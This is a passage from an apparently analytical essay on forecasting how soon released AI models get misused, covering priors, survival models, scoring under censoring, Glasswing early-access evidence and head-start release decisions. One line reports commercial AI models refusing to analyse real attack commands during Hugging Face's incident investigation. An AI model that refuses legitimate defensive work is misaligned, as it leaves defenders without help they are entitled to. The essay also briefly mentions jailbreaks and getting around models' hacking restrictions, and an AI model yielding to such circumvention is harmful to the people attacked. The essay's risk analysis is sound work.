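| Gamma(2, 100) | 6 misuses in 60 months | Gamma(8, 160) | 0.05 | 26% |
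| Gamma(3, 10) | 6 misuses in 60 months | Gamma(9, 70) | 0.13 | 52% |
| Gamma(1, 10) | 8 misuses in 60 months | Gamma(9, 70) | 0.13 | 52% |
| Gamma(1, 10) | 8 misuses in 52 months | Gamma(9, 62) | 0.15 | 56% |

The second and third priors both have a mean of 0.02, but the third is equivalent to twice as many release-months of data and lowers the forecast further. Two analysts who agree on the data could publish forecasts of 26 and 52 percent because their priors differ, so they should publish their priors too.

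The last two rows add two misuses that nobody reported, which raises the forecast from 44 to 52 percent. Those two releases also went without misuse for less time than the records show. If the difference is 8 release-months in total, the forecast rises to 56 percent.

### Related models

The calculation treats the six misuses as independent, but a developer often releases several versions of a model together, and one jailbreak may work on all of them. Shaffer and Voicu illustrate the effect with fifteen flaws in the same web framework, each with a 2 percent chance of exploitation. Assuming independence gives a 26 percent chance that attackers exploit at least one. If attackers would exploit either all of the flaws or none, the chance is only 2 percent, so assuming independence overstates the risk by a factor of about 13.

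Similarity between releases mainly affects the uncertainty of the AI forecast. If the releases come in pairs so similar that each pair gives only as much information as one release, the data count as 3 misuses in 30 release-months, and the posterior is Gamma(4, 40). The six-month forecast hardly changes, at 43 percent, but the range widens from 21–67 percent to 15–73 percent.

Real releases fall somewhere between identical and unrelated. A hierarchical model can estimate how similar they are by giving each model family its own hazard and drawing those hazards from a shared distribution. With only a few families, that estimate will depend heavily on the prior. A simpler check is to leave out one family at a time and see whether the forecast changes much.

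### What small samples can settle

Comparing two kinds of release takes far more data than forecasting an average one. Schoenfeld's formula, which *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* uses to plan a heart-failure trial, gives the number of events needed to detect a hazard ratio HR:

D = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (p(1 − p) × (ln HR)²)

Here p is the share of cases in one of the groups. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 to 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a doubled hazard and two equal groups:

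D = 7.84 / (0.25 × 0.48) ≈ 65

Detecting a tripled hazard takes about 26 events, and detecting a 50 percent increase takes about 190. If only a fifth of the releases are open-weight, detecting a doubled hazard takes about 102 events instead of 65.

These are counts of misuses, and the cohort must include more releases than that because some will have none. Suppose the monthly hazard is 0.05 for closed releases and 0.1 for open-weight ones. Within a year, people would misuse 45 percent of the closed releases and 70 percent of the open-weight ones, so the study would need about 113 releases to observe 65 misuses. If both hazards were a tenth as high, as they might be for a serious harm, it would need about 760 releases.

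With 10 misuses, a study has only about a 20 percent chance of detecting a doubled hazard. The estimated hazard ratio must be at least 3.5 to reach significance with so few events, so any study that found a significant increase would overestimate the true ratio of 2.

The formula is also optimistic for this kind of data. *Sodium channel-inhibiting drugs and cancer survival*, the plan for a study of patient records, cites Schoenfeld's warning that the calculation may be unreliable when cases were not randomly assigned to groups and the groups differ greatly in other ways. The first condition applies here, since developers do not choose at random which models to release openly.

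### Borrowing from software flaws

Because AI data are so scarce, a forecasting model could take priors from software security, but the borrowed curve shape would matter most outside the period that the AI data cover. An obvious candidate for the Weibull shape k is the value of about 0.6 that Shaffer and Voicu fitted to exploited software flaws. Suppose that one curve with k = 0.6 and another with a constant hazard both give a 45 percent chance of misuse within six months. The curve with k = 0.6 gives a 19 percent chance in the first month and a 75 percent chance within two years, while the constant hazard gives 10 percent and 91 percent.

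The fit covers only flaws that somebody exploited. The hazard of AI misuse may also rise at first, which a k below 1 rules out. A prior for k centred on 1, with most of its weight between 0.5 and 2, would allow for either a rising or a falling hazard.

Pooling the two data sets would be worse than borrowing the shape, because the six AI misuses would make up only 0.4 percent of the events when combined with the 1,362 flaws. An analyst could reduce this imbalance by giving each flaw a small weight. At a weight of 1/681, the flaws together would count as much as two misuses. No calculation can show that two is right, so the analyst should repeat the forecast with other weights, including zero.

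### Drift

A model fitted to releases from 2023 may not describe those from 2026. Lbath and colleagues found that by October 2025 AI agents could discover, confirm and patch real software flaws without human intervention. Defences, prices and criminals' habits have also changed.

Pooling old and new releases can hide such drift. Suppose that, of the 6 misuses in 60 release-months, 2 occurred in 40 release-months for models from 2023 and 4 in 20 release-months for models from 2026. With the Gamma(1, 10) prior, the six-month forecast is 29 percent from the 2023 data and 60 percent from the 2026 data. Pooling the data gives 44 percent, which would be too high for the old models and too low for the new ones.

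But the apparent drift may be chance. If the hazard had never changed, at least 4 of the 6 misuses would fall in the 2026 group about 10 percent of the time. If the drift is chance, dropping the old data would throw away two thirds of the release-months for no reason. A compromise is to halve the weight of each release for every year of its age. The 2023 releases then count an eighth as much as the new ones, and the forecast is 56 percent.

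The analyst should also keep a release's age separate from the calendar date. A new tool for removing safeguards can raise the hazard in the same month for a two-year-old AI model and a two-week-old one. A discrete-time survival model can include both age and date, since each row of data has both. Including them helps explain past misuse, but a forecast still needs an assumption about how conditions will change next year.

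Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* generally favoured updating risk models when the evidence changes, not just on fixed dates. A much more capable release or a new kind of attack campaign would justify an update. Jackson and colleagues also suggest recording the evidence for each assumption and the level of confidence in it, which makes it easier to see which assumptions a new event has undermined. A misuse model might assume, for example, that criminals need a month to adapt a new release.

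### Testing the forecasts

As with forecasts about software flaws, a fair test uses only evidence available on the forecast date. For example, a forecast dated 1 June can't use a misuse that happened in late March but became public on 10 July. The analyst fits the model to the available evidence, forecasts the next six months, and repeats this for later dates. The analyst should wait for late reports before scoring each forecast.

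A forecasting model can infer the release date from other inputs even if the date is left out. *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (2026) describes a model that predicted breast cancer risk from medical images. A separate model could infer the year from the same images fairly well, scoring 0.83 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Newer examinations had less follow-up, and the risk scores partly tracked this pattern even though the dates were not an input. Prices and benchmark scores similarly indicate roughly when an AI model came out. If the analyst treats new releases with short follow-up as safe, the forecasting model may predict low risk for a release merely because it is new.

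Calibration is the most intuitive test. Among releases given a 44 percent chance of misuse, people should misuse about 44 percent. If the forecast is perfectly calibrated, 20 such releases should produce about 9 misuses on average, and the count will fall between 5 and 13 about 96 percent of the time. But the count would also fall in that range about three times in four if the true probability were 30 percent, so passing a calibration test with 20 releases is weak evidence that the forecast is calibrated.

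The Brier score rates each forecast by the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where 1 means misuse and 0 means none, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 44 percent scores 0.31 if misuse happens and 0.19 if it does not. If the true probability is 44 percent, that forecast averages 0.246, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50 percent. Because the best achievable average depends on the true probability, scores from different cohorts are hard to compare, and it is better to compare a model with a rival forecast for the same releases.

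Censoring leaves some outcomes unknown, so the Brier score needs a correction. *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (2019) gives the usual one, which weights each known outcome by 1/G, where G is the probability that a release is observed long enough to see that outcome. Suppose that, of ten releases, one is misused in month 2, two are misused in month 5, four stop being observed in month 3, and three reach month 6 without misuse. Five of the nine releases still under observation in month 3 continue past it, so G is 5/9 from then on and each later outcome counts 1.8 times.

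| Treatment of the four unfinished cases | Brier score for a 44% forecast | Brier score for a 30% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as free of misuse | 0.230 | 0.210 |
| Handled by weighting | 0.249 | 0.274 |

The lower forecast scores better if the test counts unfinished cases as safe, but the higher one does better on the weighted score. Counting unfinished cases as safe could therefore lead testers to choose a model that underestimates risk.

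*When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) cites a proof that two standard versions of the weighted score can favour a wrong forecast if censoring depends on the covariates. This dependence is likely with AI releases, because newer models have shorter follow-up and also differ in price and capability. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) shows that weighting works if the weights correctly reflect how censoring depends on the covariates and if, given those covariates, censoring is unrelated to the time of the event. The paper also shows that weights calculated from the forecast under evaluation can reverse the ranking of forecasts, so the weights have to come from a separate estimate.

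If the release date completely determines how long observation lasts, G is either 1 or 0 once the date is known. The formula is undefined when G is 0 because it divides by G, so the analyst can score six-month forecasts only for releases that are at least six months old.

The log score avoids the weights and uses the whole curve. Jonkers and colleagues give the version for right-censored data:

score = −log f(y) for a misuse at time y, and −log S(y) for a case unfinished at time y

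Here f is the forecast's probability density and S its survival function. A misuse known only to fall between two dates contributes minus the log of the probability the forecast gave to that range. For a constant hazard λ, the total over a cohort with d misuses and M release-months is λM − d log λ. Suppose a new cohort has 3 misuses in 40 release-months. A forecast of 0.1 per month scores 10.91 and a forecast of 0.05 scores 10.99, which is too close to favor either forecast. A forecast of 0.2 scores 12.83, which is noticeably worse.

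A more complicated model should predict the time to misuse for new releases better than a constant hazard estimated from the same earlier releases. If it doesn't, its extra covariates don't help it forecast, even if they improve its fit to the old data. Its forecasts should also be compared with those of experts who gave their probabilities on the same date and used the same definition of misuse.

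It is not clear who those experts should be. Jackson and colleagues report that some workshop participants thought skilled generalist forecasters could compete with specialists on certain questions, though others doubted this for technical ones. Language models are a cheaper option. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts simulated by language models gave probabilities close to those of human experts, but were more certain and often gave much lower estimates of how far AI would increase quantities such as the number of attackers. If a language model is tested on past releases, its training data might already include the outcomes, so it should forecast only future ones.

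The AI Incident Database matched California's collision reports poorly in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. A model built and tested on such a database might therefore score well but be good only at predicting what gets recorded.

### The nearest published work

None of the closest published models estimates the time from release to misuse. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* includes rates for how quickly people switch to a substitute model and put it to use, but the available evidence doesn't determine those rates. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) uses OECD data for 2018 to 2024 to project monthly totals of AI incidents, which can be done without knowing which release people misused.

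Murray and colleagues built nine quantitative models to estimate how much harm to expect from AI-enabled hacking. Each combines the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage per attack. Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor without AI, then estimated how much AI would change it. For one model, they got the AI estimates from nine cybersecurity experts, in two rounds with a discussion in between. They used simulated experts to extend the method to the other eight. In seven of the nine models, risk was higher with the AI of the time than without it, but Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

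*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) examines which release conditions would keep the annual harm from a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview below a legal benchmark of $1 billion. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose Bayesian networks, which link causes and effects through conditional probabilities, and use phishing as their example.

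A forecaster can turn an annual rate of successful attacks into a waiting time. In an invented example, if 20 groups each make two attempts a year and 5 percent of attempts succeed, there will be an average of two successes a year and a 63 percent chance of at least one within six months. This calculation assumes that the groups start using the new model on the day of its release. The four factors that Murray and colleagues use leave out the time attackers take to adopt a model, which may be a large part of the wait.

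*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) models a different lag, the time between an AI system crossing a capability threshold and an evaluation detecting it. The threshold is the ability to do tasks that take a person about two weeks. The simulations assume that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every seven months, and that the cost of testing a task doubles when its length does. In the simulations, an evaluator who runs short of money drops the hardest tasks first.

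When money was short, a score based on the weighted share of tasks solved detected the crossing late or never. A method that fits a curve relating success to task length avoided most of this delay. Bova defines the lag as the median delay among simulations in which detection eventually happened. Leaving out the other simulations makes the weighted score look faster than it was. A Kaplan-Meier estimate would include them as cases where detection had not yet happened when the simulation ended.

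*Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) applies survival curves to repeated safeguard tests. But it measures time in attempts, which can't be converted into days without knowing how often real users attempt such attacks.

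## What could such a forecast change about a release decision?

A developer with a powerful new model can release it to everyone, restrict it to vetted users, or give defenders early access before releasing it widely. A forecast of the time to misuse is useful only if it could change that choice or the length of the defenders' head start. Whether it can depends as much on how fast defenders work as on how fast attackers do. If defenders need a year to prepare, learning that misuse will probably come after four weeks instead of two is no reason to change the plan.

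### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues against trying to contain dangerous capabilities indefinitely. The best models cost more and more to train, but the cost of reproducing any given capability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

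Toner proposes treating the gap between the leading models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already urged governments to reduce the harm from capabilities that spread, because controlling the spread gets harder as more developers appear.

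The preparations do not have to involve AI. Toner's examples include training critical infrastructure operators, planning recovery from a major cyberattack, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers them as sketches because she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee a capability, so better forecasts of capabilities make it start earlier. Restricting a model also lengthens the buffer, by delaying its end. The first misuse can come before the buffer ends, through a hosted model, or months after, if attackers need time to use the capability. A developer therefore needs to estimate both when attackers will get the capability and how long they will then take to misuse it.

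### A race between protection and access

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* gives a simple model of the first part. Selected defenders get the new model immediately, and the public gets it after w years. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, obtain an adequate substitute at a rate of a per year, whether by theft, by distillation or from a rival developer. The selected defenders put protection in place at a rate of m per year. The head start succeeds if protection comes before both the substitute and the public release:

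P = m / (m + a) × (1 − e^(−(m + a)w))

The first factor is the chance that protection arrives before the substitute if there is no public release. The second is the chance that at least one of the two arrives within the window.

The paper uses an illustrative a of 0.95, which means an average wait of about 1.05 years for a substitute. If m is 2, so that protection takes six months on average, a three-month window succeeds 35 percent of the time, a six-month window 52 percent, and a one-year window 64 percent. Even an endless window succeeds only 68 percent of the time. Doubling the defenders' speed with a six-month window raises the chance to 74 percent, so helping defenders work faster can achieve more than a longer delay.

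The formula assumes that both hazards are constant. This is doubtful for protection, because defenders rarely finish a large job on the first day. Suppose protection takes five months on average. With a constant hazard, a three-month window succeeds 41 percent of the time and a six-month window 58 percent. If protection always takes exactly five months, those figures become 0 and 67 percent, so the formula could make a worthless short window look useful.

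The formula also assumes that the two waits are independent. A new hacking technique that helped both sides would break this assumption. A defender who leaked the model would also break it, because admitting more defenders would then speed up both protection and the adversaries' access. Unauthorised users got into Claude Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, so this is a realistic concern.

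### Adding the wait for misuse

In this model, the head start fails as soon as adversaries have access, even if their first attack is months away. A forecast of the time from access to misuse can fill this gap. If misuse follows access at a constant rate of c per year, and defenders keep working at the same speed, then:

P(protection before misuse) = 1 − (1 − P) × c / (c + m)

For an immediate public release, P is 0. The table again uses a = 0.95 and m = 2, with invented values for the wait.

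| Average wait from access to misuse | Protection comes first, immediate release | Protection comes first, six-month head start | Gain from the head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 4% | 54% | 50 points |
| 3 months | 33% | 68% | 35 points |
| 6 months | 50% | 76% | 26 points |
| 1 year | 67% | 84% | 17 points |

Giving defenders a head start helps most when misuse would quickly follow access. If attackers need a year to make use of a model, defenders will often be ready even without one, so the case for holding the model back is weaker.

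### Inputs that nobody has measured

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* lists six unmeasured quantities that a real decision would need:

- how long sophisticated adversaries take to get an adequate substitute
- how long other defenders take to get one that they can legally use, and what it costs them
- how long defenders take to turn access into working protection
- how many attackers only a public release would enable, and how much harm they would do
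- how much extra protection wider access would produce, and whether a capability is cheaper to turn into attacks or into protection
- how often a provider's safeguards block legitimate defensive work, how long an exception takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive evidence on their own systems

The second quantity matters because restricting a model also delays the defenders without access to it. In the paper's baseline, these defenders obtain substitutes at a rate of 0.70 per year. After a year, 50 percent of them would have a substitute, compared with 61 percent of the adversaries. The restriction would mostly hold back opportunistic attackers, who have few other ways to get the capability.

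The last quantity mattered in July 2026, when Hugging Face investigated the intrusion into its systems. Commercial AI models refused to analyse the real attack commands, so the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme of early access to Mythos Preview, shows that even the defenders' speed is hard to estimate. About six weeks after the launch, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious bugs to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75 of them. It said the number was low partly because it was still early and partly because maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked it to slow down. It also said a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, but that average is too short if it covers only the bugs already patched.

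Nearly five months after the launch, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, out of 26,153 findings. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes. Many of the findings are minor, and some will turn out to be wrong, so the share of dangerous flaws fixed could be much higher than the overall share.

Figures from the same programme give two very different values of m. An average of two weeks per patch gives 26 per year, while 421 fixes out of 26,153 findings in five months gives about 0.04. With a six-month window and a = 0.95, the chance that protection comes first is 96 percent with the first value and 2 percent with the second. Neither value is a good estimate of how quickly the most important software can be protected.

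The adversaries' rate is no easier to estimate. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that, within a month of the Glasswing launch, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated corporate attack in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later gave 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. On a test of writing exploits, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Mythos Preview 57.2. So whether adversaries had an adequate substitute by May depends on the task and on whether they could get around GPT-5.5's restrictions on hacking.

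### What happened to attacks during Glasswing

The best evidence on a real head start comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, which follows 13 large American organisations with early access to Mythos Preview. The study compares changes in their published flaws with changes at Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from its models, and at 26 large firms from elsewhere. It follows the 26 firms only to May 2026 because some of them may have gained access in June. Comparing changes removes permanent differences between the groups, but assumes their trends would have stayed parallel without early access.

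Compared with the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.92 percentage points, from 1.42 percent before the launch. Compared with the 26 other firms, the fall in the one-month share was not statistically significant, but the share exploited within three months fell by 1.24 points, from 1.89 percent.

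However, the number of exploited flaws did not change. Suppose firms disclose 400 flaws and attackers exploit six of them, or 1.5 percent. If the firms then use AI to find another 400 that no attacker uses, the share halves to 0.75 percent, though attackers still exploit six. The study attributes the lower share to this kind of dilution.

The result is still somewhat reassuring, because publishing so many more flaws could have given attackers new targets. The later flaws had about the same predicted chance of exploitation under EPSS as the earlier ones, yet there is no sign that attackers exploited the extra ones. Firms also fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Outside researchers who had specialised in the Glasswing firms' code moved much of their work to other companies' software, which may have spread some of the benefit.

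The evidence that early access prevented attacks is weaker. The Glasswing firms had only about four zero-days a month, and attackers had probably developed most of those before the launch, so any benefit could take longer to appear. The counts can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction. Exploitation is also detected later in Chinese products. The first evidence of it came a median of 175 days after a flaw's publication for Chinese firms and on the day of publication for Glasswing firms. Because so few firms had early access, the study calls the fall in the exploited share suggestive rather than established.

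The study's biggest limitation for a release decision is that it compares firms with and without the model while the public had no access to it. The comparison is evidence about giving the model to defenders, but not about keeping it from attackers, because it can't show what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

### Choosing the length of a head start

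Landolt and colleagues calculate a window length by modeling the release as a game. The developer first commits to a window, then an attacker and a defender each choose their best response. For Mythos Preview, the window with the highest payoff was 24 one-week rounds, or about 168 days. In the game, this window reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with an immediate public release.

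That number depends heavily on the assumptions. The best window is 84 days if the game has one software flaw instead of two. A higher cost of delay would shorten it, and Landolt and colleagues had no public data on that cost. They took each side's success rates from five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1. Those estimates were based on benchmarks and on the Zero Day Clock, which probably exaggerates the speed-up.

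The case for some head start is stronger. When Landolt and colleagues varied the success rates, a head start did better than both immediate release and full withholding in 80 to 95 percent of the simulations for each new model.

A developer also doesn't have to set the length of the delay in advance. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends tying the public release to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems. In May, Anthropic said it would release a model of this class once it had stronger safeguards, and Fable 5 followed 63 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. A developer can restrict particular uses as well. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model, with safeguards on the public version that block or limit risky work. A forecast for such a release has to cover the safeguarded version, because that is the one most people can misuse.

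### When a rough forecast is enough

An imprecise forecast can still be enough to decide whether to delay a release. Suppose that misuse before protection would cost society $400 million, and that a six-month delay would cost $100 million in lost benefits. The delay is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of timely protection by more than 25 percentage points. With the rates used in the table, it does so when the average wait from access to misuse is below about six and a half months. The developer would therefore make the same decision whether the average wait was one week or three months.

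Ten recorded misuses might be enough to decide whether the head start is worthwhile. If the estimated average wait were two months, the 95 percent interval would run from about one to four months, and the head start would be worthwhile across that whole range. An estimate of six months, with an interval of about 3 to 11 months, would not settle the question. Uncertainty about the other inputs could also change the answer.

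Early warning can also help more than a longer restriction. In the example with a six-month window and a 52 percent chance of success, extending the window by three months raises the chance to 60 percent. If defenders instead start preparing three months before the model exists, the chance rises to 71 percent, because adversaries can't obtain a substitute for a capability that nobody has yet. This assumes defenders work equally fast without the model, which is plausible for training staff or planning a recovery but not for using AI to find flaws.

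### When a forecast could mislead

A precise probability can make the inputs seem better known than they are. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* tested 2,048 combinations of assumptions and found the best of four release policies for each. Keeping the model under controlled access was best in 7.7 percent of combinations when the assumed ranges were narrow and in 32.3 percent when they were wide. These percentages reflect the chosen ranges, not the probability that a policy is right. A developer that already wants to release or withhold a model could find reasonable-looking inputs to support that choice. Publishing the inputs and the range of results makes this harder, as does choosing the decision rule before seeing the forecast.

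Publishing the forecast could change what attackers do. A warning that a model will soon make some crime easy may give criminals the idea, and a detailed account of which defences are late would show them where to look. An attacker who has a secret exploit and learns that defenders will soon search the same code has a reason to use it quickly. After Anthropic publicly announced Glasswing, the number of zero-days at the participating firms did not change significantly, but the counts are too small to rule out a modest increase. A developer could publish the overall probability and share the operational details only with defenders.

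Defenders may respond to the forecast too. If a forecast of misuse within three months leads them to prevent that misuse, the forecast will look wrong when scored. The forecaster therefore has to state which release policy and defences they assumed.

These methods are weakest for rare catastrophes. Toner accepts that even a single attack could be catastrophic, and that the buffer may be too short to prevent one. Suppose a release has a hazard of 0.01 per year for an attack that would cause $100 billion in damage. The expected loss is about $1 billion a year. Waiting for the first attack to improve the estimate would be irresponsible, and it would take around 300 release-years without an attack to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the hazard is no higher than 0.01 per year.

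For such harms, a developer has to rely on expert judgement and on earlier steps it can observe, such as a jailbreak that works or a banned user who returns with a better method. It can decide in advance which of these steps would lead it to restrict a hosted model. It can no longer restrict access once it has published the weights, so uncertainty about a catastrophic harm is a reason to delay an open-weight release, even when the forecast is too vague to determine how long the delay should be.
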